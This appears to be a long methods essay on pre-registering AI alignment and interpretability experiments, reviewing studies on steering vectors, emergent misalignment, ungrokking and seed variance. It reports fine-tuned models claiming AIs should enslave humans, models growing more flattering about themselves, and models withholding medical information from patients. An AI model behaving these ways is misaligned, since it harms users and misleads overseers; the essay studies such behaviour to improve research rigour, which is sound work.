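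### A headline that depends on the metric

The paper's title refers to another result. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer, to see which words the model would rank highest if it stopped there. Nadaf counted a task as readable on a given model if the lens placed the right answer in its top ten more than 10% of the time, and as steerable if the vector's average accuracy exceeded 10%. Of 72 combinations of task and model, ten were steerable but not readable, and three were the reverse.

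The paper gives two contradictory accounts of its original expectation. The abstract says the lens was expected to fail wherever steering failed, which would leave no combinations that were readable but not steerable. The introduction says Nadaf expected to find such combinations. A dated plan stating the hypothesis would show which version came first.

The counts also seem to depend on the metric. The paper defines steering success as the average over the eight wordings, but its counts match the accuracy of the best wording. With the averages from its appendix, nine combinations are steerable but not readable and eight are readable but not steerable, compared with the reported ten and three. The readability scores may also come from the best wording, so the recount isn't clearly fairer. But researchers who invent a category after seeing the data need to define it and apply the definition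 as written, especially when the main result depends on whether they use the average or the maximum.

### A study that froze its tolerances

Shi and colleagues examined a dispute over whether AI models' representations of the world converge as the models grow. Before each registered experiment, they froze their predictions, settings and decision rules, and logged the time of each freeze. When they added new language models, they froze the plan before downloading the models.

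For some experiments, the researchers trained the two networks in each pair separately and counted the pairs whose representations agreed within a tolerance fixed in advance. They called agreement reliable if the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of agreeing pairs was above 90%, unreliable if the upper bound was below 80%, and inconclusive otherwise. With 96 pairs, agreement was reliable if 92 or more pairs agreed and unreliable if 69 or fewer did. The car-repair plan had no inconclusive category.

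The researchers also had a rule that if a clear trend missed its registered threshold, the paper must report both the test result and the size of the trend. One trend of 0.57 was not significant after correction (p = 0.23), so their decision rule counted it as absent. The paper reports it as absent, but also gives the figure and warns that the test had little statistical power. Reporting both stops researchers from presenting a near miss as a success, and readers from mistaking it for proof of no effect.

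The paper's list of registered predictions prints the failures in bold. Several concern a correction for chance resemblance, which earlier researchers had used to argue that one trend with model size was mostly an artefact:

| Registered prediction or label | Result |
|---|---|
| The correction weakens the trend by at least 0.10 in the Pythia family | It fell by 0.034, and the researchers skipped three tests that depended on success |
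| Correcting each pair of layers separately keeps the trend's direction in the LLaMA-1 family | The trend reversed, from 0.68 to −0.88 |
| Without a penalty on large weights, separately trained networks disagree about which images are most alike | With the larger training set, 96 of 96 pairs agreed |
| Networks trained for two different objectives order distances alike and differ only by a stretching of them | The best stretch removed only 15% of the difference left after simple rescaling |
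| "Genuine global loss", if compressing all models to the same width changes the trend by at most 0.1 | The rule returned this label, which was "false as worded" |

The last row shows a gap in the explanations. The trend barely changed, so the result fell inside a registered branch, but that branch was named for a lost trend, and the trend was still there. The test showed only that width did not cause the trend. The researchers kept the registered label and said it was wrong, which is more informative than quietly renaming it. They could have avoided the problem by naming the branch "width makes no difference".

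They later traced the failed prediction about similar images to an error in their design, because the theorem they were testing did not cover that measure. Anyone can check this explanation by reading the theorem, so the evidence for it is independent of the outcome, which lessens the concern that it is a convenient excuse. They also derived a new result for this measure and registered predictions from it for a second experiment. The predictions held, but the new result guaranteed agreement for at most 4.7% of the images, so it explains little of the agreement they had seen.

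The paper lists 12 deviations from its plans. The plan for the Pythia experiment required two versions of the analysis code to agree, and they failed this check because of rounding differences smaller than one part in a trillion. The researchers decided to accept the mismatch after seeing the experiment's result. That would be worrying if the result had favoured them, but it went against their main prediction.

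### Is interpretability too exploratory to register?

In 2023, researchers studying a small maze-solving network used a looser form of pre-registration than a full plan. During training, the network had earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner of the maze. The researchers wanted to know where it would go when the cheese was elsewhere. They each wrote down predictions during the project, promised to publish whatever they found, and invited readers to make their own predictions before seeing the results.

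Their questionnaire asked for probabilities, such as the chance that editing the network's activity could cut its visits to the cheese by 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% without greatly reducing its visits to the corner. Forecasters also divided 100% between a single internal goal, several goals that depend on context, and "something else weirder", which let them put a probability on explanations the team had not listed. But some questions depended on what the team "will conclude", or on whether something would be "obviously interpretable", so the researchers had to judge their own success. The forecasts recorded how surprised people were, but did not commit the team to any analysis.

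Many interpretability researchers could object that their field allows no more than this. When a project starts, they often don't know which layer matters or which concepts the network uses, so a plan would commit them to the wrong things. All 12 of Nadaf's ranges were wrong, which seems to support this objection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its recommendations.

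The objection is sound for the search, but papers usually go on to make claims such as "this direction controls bad advice," which other people may use to monitor or repair a model. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with 1,000 features before singling out ten. No plan could have named the ten in advance, but once researchers have found them, they can register what each should do on new prompts. Shi and colleagues were still able to explore after registering their study. In a follow-up they labeled exploratory because it was unplanned, they took image features from the last layer instead of the middle one, which raised the overlap between image models and text encoders about fourfold.

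Registration may also protect too little. Some alignment researchers warn that two independent implementations of the same steering experiment might reach opposite findings, because the vectors come from synthetic data whose hidden quirks also affect the model. They give no example of such a pair, but Nadaf's figures make the possibility plausible. On one Llama model, the vectors for antonyms scored from 10% to 92%, depending on which of eight wordings the prompts used. Two teams that each registered a different wording could therefore follow their plans and still contradict each other. Registering several wordings and a rule for combining their results would reduce this risk. Having a second team build the experiment from the written plan alone would directly test whether independent implementations agree.

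### Which parts can be registered

Controls are the easiest part, because researchers can choose them without knowing what they will find. Shuffled labels and random directions need no new training of the model, and many such controls cost little more than running it again. (Checks that decide whether a prediction can be scored at all belong with them, and matter even more in experiments that train a model.)

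Researchers can also fix their metrics in advance. The plan should specify whether success means reaching a certain score or improving on the control, and whether the score is the average or the best result across many settings. If it is the best, researchers should choose the setting using one set of prompts and measure its accuracy on another.

The third part is to confirm the finding on data not used in the search. New prompts guard against chance patterns, and new models test whether a finding holds beyond one network. Shi and colleagues fitted a formula for the size of the chance correction to 11 language models and froze its predictions for the seven Pythia models. The formula ranked the corrections correctly in all 307 comparisons where it predicted a clear difference, although their main prediction about the same models failed.

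The car-repair team could use its 100 questions to search all 768 versions, then register the best one and test it on 300 new questions. The plan would count gibberish separately from harmless answers and compare the bad-advice direction with 20 random directions of the same length. If the bad-advice direction reduced harm more than any of them, the p-value would be 1/21, or 0.048. The team could also predict that adding the direction to the model as it was before training on wrong advice will produce bad advice, which is equivalent to forcing A on while the input is off. The paper should still report the failed prediction about layer 16 and the number of versions the team tried before it found one that worked.

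## Pre-registration in experiments on how training generalizes

Even if the bad-advice direction passes every new test, it was found in only one trained model. The car-repair team's original hypothesis was about what wrong advice does to models in general, so the team also needs to know whether training again would give the same result. Researchers have studied this for emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training, which was itself unforeseen.

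### How an accident became a category

Betley and colleagues first found the effect in GPT-4o. They did so by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Evans (2025) describes the experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the discovery. In the training examples, a user asks for simple code and gets code with a security flaw that nobody points out. The team then asked the trained model unrelated questions, such as what it thought about humans and AIs. Its answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans and expressions of admiration for Nazis.

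Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code gave almost no such answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce them. They also did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code and given a reason. Flaws in the code alone therefore don't explain the effect, and the deception may matter more.

The experts in the team's pre-registered survey had not expected the result either. Evans ended the talk by asking whether researchers could learn to predict such behaviour instead of finding it by accident.

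The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original paper's best-known rate, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions the team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 pre-registered questions, the rate was 6%.

### The forking-paths objection

In an online discussion of a follow-up study, one critic argued that forking paths (analysis choices that could have gone differently with different data) had inflated the original evidence. The original team had not explained how it chose the eight questions. On the pre-registered questions, the critic noted, the insecure-code model's rate of 5.7% was barely higher than the 5.2% of a "jailbroken" model, one trained to comply with harmful requests. Some of the high rates also came from questions formatted to look like the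 coding examples. The follow-up study found a stronger effect, but it trained its models on bad advice and tested them on open-ended requests for advice, so the harmful behavior did not have to generalize as far.

One of the follow-up's researchers replied that going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to telling someone to murder their husband is a big leap, even if both are advice. The two were disagreeing about the meaning of "broad", which nobody had defined before seeing the results. The car-repair team has the same problem with "technical".

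The objection about selected questions is easiest to check with new ones. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences covering eight kinds of misalignment, and had models complete them after training on either secure or insecure code. GPT-4o did 13.4 percentage points worse after insecure code than after secure code, so the effect doesn't depend on the original eight questions. But of 12 open models, only two showed the effect in both training runs, while three showed it in one run and seven in neither.

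Training on bad advice gives higher rates:

| Training data | Model | Test questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 8 selected afterwards | 20% |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 48 pre-registered | 6% |
| Insecure code | Qwen3-32B | Chua and colleagues' tests | 0% |
| Bad medical advice | Qwen3-32B | Chua and colleagues' tests | about 42% |
| Bad medical advice | Circuit study's model | 168 on other subjects | 26.8% |
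| Risky financial advice | Circuit study's model | The same 168 | 34.5% |
| Extreme sports advice | Circuit study's model | The same 168 | 27.3% |

The Qwen3-32B figures are from Chua and colleagues, as reported by Schreiber and Goldstein. The last three rows come from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). The studies used different graders and thresholds, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that rescoring the same answers with another grader changes the rate substantially. Still, the two Qwen3-32B results are hard to attribute to grading. The effect is easy to reproduce with the right data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different early training all became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three datasets.

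Li and colleagues tested the critic's idea that harm spreads more easily to prompts similar to the fine-tuning data. They collected 822 prompts from a public chat site, keeping those that a small model gave an evil answer to when told to be evil. They then measured how far each prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Closer prompts got more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the layer with the best correlation, though other layers showed the same pattern.

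The researchers also rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing its content. Misalignment was about half as common with the code versions. The term "misalignment" may also cover more than one phenomenon. The internal directions for misalignment from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

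The critic was therefore right about the 20%, and largely right that distance matters. But the basic category meets the four criteria for a post hoc category fairly well. The comparison with secure code could have counted against it, other teams can apply it to their own models, and it has held up on new questions and datasets. The evidence still supports the claim that training on narrow harmful data can make some models misbehave elsewhere, mostly on prompts that resemble the data. This is more modest than the claim that made headlines. Rao and colleagues add that seemingly minor properties of the data can change the result considerably.

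Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is "predictable", but they developed their measure after the effect was well known. Registering predictions for a dataset nobody has trained on yet would be a stronger test.

### Five outcomes, written in advance

*Natural Ungrokking* is a much more tightly pre-registered study of what a model keeps from its training. Two Harvard researchers trained language models with 11.5 million parameters each from scratch and tracked how well they followed a simple grammatical rule. After "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she", although "he" is more common in the training text overall. In one run on web text, the model followed the rule on 94% of test items by step 925, but on almost none by step 3,500. It still handled "Tom cried because" correctly, where the rule calls for the more common pronoun. The title refers to "grokking",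 in which a model suddenly starts to generalize late in training.

The researchers registered five classes for how such a run could end. A program assigned them in this order:

| Class | Accuracy on sentences like "Sue cried because" |
|---|---|
| Unstable | Still varying by 0.2 or more near the end |
| Recovered | Ends at 0.8 or above |
| Displaced | Reached 0.8 at some point but ends at 0.6 or below |
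| Partial | Reached 0.8 and ends between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Never | Never reached 0.8 |

Every possible run falls into exactly one class, so there is no gap like the one between 2% and 10% in the car-repair plan. The class names work less well. A model that learned the rule and never lost it counts as "recovered". Only one of the nine web runs for this rule was classed as "displaced", although displacement is the paper's main explanation for the loss. Of the other eight, six were "unstable" and two were "never". The paper also classifies the three runs on the full web text inconsistently, as unstable in one table and as displaced in another.

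The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories full of girls' names followed by "she", and in none of the nine on web text. One web run came close, ending at 0.770 and missing the threshold for survival by 0.03. Because the researchers had fixed that threshold beforehand, they could not dispute whether the rule had survived in that run.

The same run broke another prediction. The researchers measured the model's preference for "she" over "he" directly, as

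margin = average of [log P(she) − log P(he)],

taken over prompts with a girl's name. They had predicted how this margin would turn out in every run, on the assumption that all web runs would end below 50% accuracy. The run at 0.770 did not, so the prediction failed and set off a falsifier, a result they had said in advance would refute their claim. The paper describes the run as "just above" the 50% mark, which is generous for 77%.

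A reworded rule, that the margin is positive exactly when accuracy exceeds 50%, fits all 18 runs. But the researchers did not register this rule, so the original prediction still counts as failed. They could test the new rule on 18 further models, which they trained with other random seeds and have deliberately not looked at.

### When a gate voids a welcome result

Two registered checks, called validity gates, decide which of the study's predictions are unscoreable, meaning neither passed nor failed:

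- **The instrument gate** concerns the margin. A run counts only if its margin reaches 0.5 at some point, which means that the model once considered "she" roughly 1.6 times as likely as "he". If fewer than two of the three runs in a group qualify, the group gets no verdict on its margin.
- **The intervention gate** concerns edits to the training text. If an edit aimed at one rule also damages at least two of four unrelated rules, the researchers can't attribute the result to the rule they meant to change.

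The second gate ruled out a result the researchers wanted. To test whether the rule depends on its evidence in the text, they changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in TinyStories, in 43.7%, 64.5% or all of the eligible places. At 64.5%, the rule disappeared in all three runs, as predicted. But in two of those runs the model had also become less reliable at choosing between "a" and "an", so the researchers recorded both predictions for that group as unscoreable.

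They may have discarded a correct result. Changing every "she" did not trigger the gate, so the damage at 64.5% could well have been an accident of those training runs. Still, the gate clearly meets the first criterion for a legitimate exception, because its outcome went against the people who wrote it.

The instrument gate is weaker because it depends on the quantity it is meant to protect. The researchers tried to bring the rule back by adding sentences with girls' names and "she" to the web text. At the highest dose, the margin stayed below 0.5 in every run. The added text had failed to revive the rule, which also made the prediction about the margin impossible to score. In a later test, a falsifier could not be triggered for the same reason. An independent check would be better, such as trying the measure on models already known to follow the rule.

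The attempt to revive the rule also produced the study's most important partial falsification. Every scoreable prediction about destroying the rule came true, but the predicted revival never happened, even when the evidence for the rule was three times as dense as the evidence that sustains it in TinyStories. This result met one of the study's criteria for falsification, and the researchers reported as their headline finding that rules are easy to destroy and hard to restore. That contrast is a post hoc category, since they had predicted a revival.

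About a third of the added sentences had arrived after the rule collapsed, so they may have come too late. To test this, the researchers registered an amendment, with a named outcome for every branch, and put all the added sentences before the collapse. None of the three new runs recovered. One followed the rule perfectly while the extra sentences kept coming and lost it when they stopped. This is good evidence for the contrast, though the finding about restoring rests on a single rule in very small models. A second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", was just as easy to destroy, but the researchers did not try to restore it.

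Of the 42 predictions in the full ledger, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. Two of seven falsifiers fired. The researchers recorded one prediction as failed because it missed by 0.008, and another because a gate they had expected to fail stayed valid, even though this helped them. Of the 34 scored predictions, 65% passed, but that share means little by itself because some of the passes were easy, such as the prediction that a tiny dose of extra sentences would not revive the rule. The ledger is useful mainly because readers can see which claims failed.

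### A collapse that was a scoring fault

Researchers often discover that an instrument is faulty only after it produces a startling result. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) studied whether training a model to prefer some answers over others weakens its other abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax. The model had four billion parameters and worked with company filings. Yuan tested it on three tasks with 160 items each: extracting details from a passage, writing a structured request to a software tool, and sorting questions into five categories.

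In a pilot, accuracy on extraction seemed to collapse to 55% partway through training. Of the 72 answers marked wrong, 69 differed from the answer key only in form, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". When Yuan accepted such variants, accuracy was 98.1%. Yuan then froze the new scoring rule, registered the plan and ran the main experiment with eight training runs, six of which nobody had seen.

The correction could only raise the score, which is normally a warning sign. But Yuan applied the same rule to the model before training, and anyone can check that "Item 1" and "1" refer to the same section. The fault also reappeared in the main experiment, where average accuracy at that stage was 61.6% under the old rule and 98.8% under the new one. So the explanation meets all four criteria. It still rests on a judgment about what the task is for, since a program that expects "Item 1" might fail on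 "1". Yuan reports these variants separately, so readers can decide whether to count them as correct.

Yuan lists three falsified hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What happened |
|---|---|
| All three tasks stay within 5 points of their starting accuracy | Extraction did (−0.55), the tool requests narrowly failed the test (−3.52), and sorting fell by 30.16 |
| Extraction collapses partway through training | The scoring rule caused the apparent collapse |
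| The model separates good from bad writing more strongly than right from wrong tool choices, at every stage | True at two of four stages with the number format used in training, and at none with another |

The second comes from the pilot, so the registered plan tested only the other two. The first failed, and the plan already specified that Yuan would report the tasks one by one if any fell outside the range. The word "graded" in the title therefore describes an outcome Yuan had planned for. After seeing the results, Yuan suggested that sorting suffered most because its one-label answers looked least like the long texts used in training. With only three tasks, Yuan claims only that this explanation is consistent with the data.

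Yuan committed the plan to a private repository in June 2026 and made it public in October, so outsiders cannot confirm when it was written.

### A check that failed in all four conditions

*Alignment Backfire*, the pre-registered study of groups of AI agents, handled a failed check very differently. It varied the agents' instructions rather than their training, but the same problem could arise in a training experiment. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, a version of the same work, Fukui (2026) put ten agents in a simulated residential facility where an authority figure became more and more coercive. Fukui instructed some of the agents to refuse harmful acts and protect others. In English, the instruction reduced what Fukui calls collective pathology, but in Japanese the instruction increased it.

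Those results came from a model called Llama 3.3. Fukui's last study repeated the experiment with two other models. Fukui first ran a pilot to check that the instruction raised each model's use of protective words by more than 20%, and replaced one candidate that fell short. In the main experiment, both models fell short of that threshold in both languages. The largest increase was 17%, compared with 63% and 141% for Llama.

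Fukui kept all the data and treated the failure as a finding, on the grounds that each model responds to such an instruction in its own way. Keeping the data was right, but the same check had excluded a model in the pilot and excluded nothing in the main study. The interpretation also meant that no result of the check could have counted against the idea that the instruction was working in some way. More protective language is the intended effect, no change is "functional indifference", and less is part of a profile called "complete assimilation".

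Fukui concedes that the instruction may not have influenced these models and that the profiles are "hypothesis-generating". There is some evidence that it did. In English, the instruction significantly reduced the pathology score of GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.012), but it had no significant effect on the other model's score (p = 0.167). A validity gate would have made the claims about how the instruction works unscoreable and left the scores in the paper. The gate would have needed a better check than protective vocabulary, which is also one of the three components of the pathology score.

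An earlier study in the same paper has a problem that no gate would have caught. Fukui told agents to address individuals by name, expecting this to reduce pathology. None of the main predictions held, and Fukui made an unanticipated result the main finding: the instruction raised both the pathology score and a second score, for "dissociation", a pattern Fukui calls iatrogenic, meaning that the treatment causes the harm. Writing M for private monologue, S for sexual content and P for protective speech, each on a standardised scale, the two scores are

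pathology = M + S − P

dissociation = M + P − S.

The two scores sum to 2M, so if both rise, monologue (M) must have risen. In the Japanese groups, pathology went from −0.120 to 0.434 and dissociation from −0.210 to 1.120, so M rose from about −0.17 to 0.78, while S − P fell from about 0.05 to −0.34. The agents produced more text marked as private thought, and less sexual content relative to protective speech. By that second measure, they behaved slightly better. The alarming category comes largely from the overlap between the scores, since both include monologue.

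Fukui's abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but according to the methods section, the first was exploratory. The reversal between English and Japanese first appeared in that study.

### Why a thousand answers can count as one observation

Two training runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds can produce models that behave differently. The seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and it determines things such as the order of the training examples.

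Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model with two seeds and scored alignment from 0 to 10. For Llama-3.1-70B, insecure code lowered the score by 0.99 points with one seed (not significant) and by 2.06 with the other (significant). Each of these two trained models completed 720 sentences. Thousands more completions would have measured each model's alignment more precisely, but would not have shown what result a third seed would give. Although the study covers over a million responses, it has only two independent tests of insecure code's effect on each open model.

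The arithmetic is simple. If a team trains s models and puts n questions to each, the uncertainty of the average result is roughly

variance = (variance between seeds) / s + (variance between answers) / (s × n).

More questions shrink only the second part. With one model, the first part stays at its full size however many questions the team asks.

In Yuan's sorting task, eight runs started from the same model and used the same data, but their final accuracies ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%. If Yuan had treated the 160 answers from each run as 1,280 independent observations, the 90% interval for the average would have been about 2.2 points either way. Calculated from the eight runs, the interval is 5.5 points either way. The seeds differ so much that a single run, even with unlimited questions, could easily have been seven or eight points off.

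Variation across test items also matters if the claim is meant to hold for other items of the same kind. The eight models made 45 new errors on the tool requests, but these fell on only 17 items, and five items accounted for 28 of the errors. Yuan therefore calculated one interval across seeds and another across items, and required both to stay within 5 points. For the tool requests, only the interval across seeds met this requirement.

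A company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release gives dangerous advice needs to test that model on many questions, but it doesn't need to retrain it with new seeds. The claim that "training on insecure code causes misalignment" is about a training procedure rather than one model. Each training run is a single trial of that procedure, so testing the claim requires several runs with different seeds.

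*Natural Ungrokking* used only three seeds in each group and required a result to appear in at least two of them. A result that occurs in half of all runs would meet this standard half the time. Suppose a team compares three models trained on bad data with three trained on good data, and all three trained on bad data do worse than every model in the other group. If the data made no difference, this would happen once in 20 times, so even a perfect result only just reaches the usual 5% threshold. With four models of each kind, it would happen once in 70 times. Extra runs are practical for small models. One run in *Natural Ungrokking* took about half an hour on a single graphics processor.

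Seeds that take little compute to run also give a team one more thing to search through. If an effect appears in only a fifth of runs, a team that tries ten seeds has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. *Natural Ungrokking* has a rule against adding seeds after reading a verdict. New seeds also leave much of the experiment unchanged, including the starting model and the training data. If a quirk of the data causes the effect, as response length caused the rapid recovery that Rao and colleagues examined, every seed will reproduce it.

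The car-repair team trained one model on wrong advice and one on correct advice, and counted 10 harmful answers from the first and 1 from the second. The p-value of about 0.005 for that difference applies only to those two models. Asking the first model 300 new machinery questions would likewise test only whether that model is worse on machinery. To learn about the effects of the training in general, the team would have to train several more models on the same wrong advice and ask each of them all 200 questions. If the harmful answers then cluster under medicine in one model and tax in another, the "technical subjects" pattern was specific to a single training run.

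## Rules for registering alignment experiments and reporting unforeseen results

The car-repair team has one trained model, a result that fits no branch of its plan, and a category it thought of afterwards, so it needs a second experiment with a better plan. Researchers have published templates for such plans, and several papers from 2026 show how to report failed predictions.

### What a plan should contain

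In Vaccaro's template, researchers fill in details that a study of people would not need. They name the exact version of each model and, if they reach it over the internet, the date they used it, because a provider can change a model without renaming it. They copy every prompt word for word. If another model grades the answers, they give its version and prompt, and say what they will do if it refuses to grade an answer. They also confirm that they have not started collecting data.

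In a separate part of the template, researchers report how many prompts they piloted, which models they tried them on, and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. Testing fifteen prompts before choosing one isn't necessarily wrong, but the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected result, and readers can only allow for this if they know about the other fourteen. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can still leave pilots out, and argues only that a public record makes lying riskier.

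A plan can also include decisions that depend on early results, as long as it gives the rule for making them. In Vaccaro's example, researchers add context to the prompt if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%. Similarly, the car-repair team could have registered a rule to double the fine-tuning once, before asking any of the 200 other questions, if fewer than 30% of the car-repair answers were harmful.

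### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

If a model is already public, a team can try out many prompts and analyses on it before registering anything. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their prompts and analysis on current models, register them with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run the test on the first qualifying model released. They can't have tuned anything to that model because it did not exist when they registered. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, so it might name model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score.

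Thomas and colleagues tried this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when presumably none were. In the other, models read food diaries for two consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day was the correct answer about half the time. The researchers tested 11 set-ups on 20 models and counted a set-up as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs. On the next model released, 73.9% of the hacks failed for the first question and 72.7% for the second. The researchers also followed their own protocol, registering in March 2026 and waiting for the next eligible model. Six of the seven set-ups that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

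The protocol therefore stops most hacks but lets about a quarter through. This may overstate its effect, because 53% is a low threshold for 100 pairs of diaries. A model that picked days at random would reach it about 31% of the time. Among such models, 69% of the "hacks" would disappear at the next release by chance alone, close to the reported 72.7%. Models that can judge calories should vary less than random guessing, so chance probably explains only part of the figure. Thomas and colleagues chose a low threshold to catch small distortions, and also report results for other thresholds.

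This protocol suits claims about models in general, such as the car-repair team's original hypothesis. The team could register its training data and settings now and use them on the next open model of a similar size. A failure to replicate would be hard to interpret because emergent misalignment appears in some models and not in others. The effect might be real in the first model but absent from the second, so the team would also have to retrain the first model with new seeds to check.

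### Cheap experiments, arbitrary choices and slow journals

Horton and colleagues doubted that registration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar. Vaccaro replied that something has to replace the expense that used to slow a search down. Medicine has a precedent for this in meta-analyses, which pool the results of published studies. Anyone can redo a meta-analysis at almost no cost with different rules about which studies to include. For that reason, medical researchers now widely support registering meta-analyses, and have a registry for them called PROSPERO.

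A team can explore without a plan for as long as it likes and register only the test it will base its claim on. Horton and colleagues are right about the effort involved in registering more than that. A careful plan takes longer to write than a quick experiment takes to run, and nobody is going to write a plan for every quick run.

Another objection is that if 2,430 versions of an experiment are defensible, registering any single one is arbitrary. Vaccaro concedes this and suggests registering a set of versions, with a rule for combining the results. The car-repair team could register six versions, using three wordings of each question and two graders, and commit to reporting all six. The rule for combining them should depend on the claim. An average is reasonable for "this training makes models more harmful". For "this repair makes the model safe", the worst of the six results is the better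 summary, because users will word their questions in many different ways.

Registered reports are hard to use in computer science, where researchers publish mostly at conferences with fixed deadlines and study models that soon go out of date. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, studied the "harness" around a language model, meaning the prompts, token limits and answer-reading code that people can change without retraining the model. They froze four plans between 30 September and 3 November 2026, and wrote the second after seeing the results of the first. The series would have taken many months if a journal had reviewed each plan.

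Public registration without review makes more sense for a fast series like this one. Review is worth the wait when a test is expensive or when people will act on the result, for example if a company plans to rely on an internal signal to detect deception. Review also fits the protocol of Thomas and colleagues, since reviewers can read the plan while the researchers wait for the next model.

Alignment researchers can already use general registries. Thomas and colleagues registered on AsPredicted, which has a short form with eight fields, and Xu and Chen put their fourth plan on the Open Science Framework. A registry built for alignment research would be most useful if it had separate fields for model versions, training seeds, graders and branches, because a program could then check much of a paper against its plan. Vaccaro suggests that journals and conferences ask all authors whether they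 registered their study and, if not, why not, and consider a separate track for registered work. A journal for alignment research could also publish registered reports.

### What a file hash proves

SHA-256, the most common kind of hash, is a string of 64 characters computed from a file, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a team publishes the hash of its plan in June and the plan itself in October, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan has not changed since June. The team can therefore prove what it predicted without revealing its ideas early.

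Proving that a plan came before the results depends on somebody outside the team recording the date. A team can fake a timestamp in its own repository by resetting its computer's clock or rewriting the repository's history. Even with a public hash, a team could publish the hashes of three plans, one for each likely result, and later reveal only the plan that came true. A public registry prevents this if every entry names its study and nobody can delete it. A team could still do it with registrations that stay private until the team chooses to release them.

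None of this proves that the data did not exist when the plan was registered. Readers have to take the authors' word for it, unless the experiment used a model that came out after the registration.

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, a study of language-model networks, states that it relied on private records. The lack of a public record hardly matters for the study's main prediction, which failed, since nobody has a reason to backdate a wrong prediction, but it matters more for a later prediction that succeeded.

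Xu and Chen held themselves to a much stricter standard. In their fourth study, they did not commit one set of hashes before the first model call of the replication stage. They therefore label all of that study's results descriptive, even though they had registered the study publicly. Without those hashes, readers can't rule out that something had changed, though their absence doesn't show that anything had.

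### Three ways to report failed predictions

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether language models can predict their own behaviour, or only that of AI assistants in general. They first explored part of their data. They then wrote down 13 predictions with numerical limits, and the text they would publish if any failed, before scoring the rest of the data once. Nine predictions held, one held partly, and three failed.

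Fallback text is useful because authors write it before they know which prediction will fail, and so before they are tempted to call a failure "mixed". Blandfort and Pawar predicted that models would be slightly better at predicting themselves than at predicting others, and that this advantage would be concentrated in two of the tests. The advantage was as small as they expected but was not concentrated in those tests, and they counted the whole prediction among the three failures.

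Holding back part of the data also kept them from reporting a false finding. One of their methods predicted a model's behaviour from how it acted in invented scenarios. On the first part of the data, the correlation was 0.22 higher when the program that invented the scenarios could see the real test questions. On the held-back part, it was 0.01 lower.

They were less careful with a finding they had not planned. Their abstract reports "one robust effect" of asking a model about itself, that its answers become more flattering. They disclose only in the body of the paper that they added this comparison after seeing the final data. A related registered prediction held, so the effect may well be real, but the abstract should also identify the comparison as unplanned, because many readers get no further.

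*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports that models mostly decline to predict a share price when they get only the question, but make a prediction 54% of the time when they also see a panel of market indicators. An appendix separates decisions made before the data existed, decisions made after other data but before the relevant data, and decisions made after the results. The middle group is useful because much of the work in a fast project belongs there. For example, Aggarwal designed one test after an earlier training run had collapsed. Labeling that test simply "confirmatory" or "exploratory" would have hidden that it was designed after some data had been seen but before the relevant data existed. The appendix also lists two predictions that turned out wrong.

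Aggarwal's study also shows that fixing a threshold in advance does not make it a good one. Before training a small model to decline unknowable questions, Aggarwal set a target of 42 on a measure of truthfulness. Three quarters of the questions in the final test were unknowable, so a model that declined everything would have scored 50. Aggarwal had based the target on questions with a different mix. Similarly, Xu and Chen found that an automated search for better prompts raised a model's accuracy by 34 percentage points, to about 54%, which the model could have matched by always giving the same answer.

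Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, tested whether models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. The paper has a table that sets each registered analysis beside the one Gringras ran. These are some of its entries:

| Registered | As run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out pilot data | 540 of the 785 scores behind the main results came from a pilot | Most of the evidence is not from the registered experiment |
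| No system prompt | A one-line system prompt | Unknown |
| Exclude empty answers when testing whether each model withholds too much | Gave empty answers the worst score | With the registered method, five of six models meet the criterion |
| Test the gap between patients and doctors for each model | Did so, and added a test across all models | Three of five models show a significant gap, and the headline p-value of 0.003 is for the models together |
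| Revise the main grader's prompt if it disagrees too much with doctors | Did not run the check | Nobody knows whether the grader would have passed |

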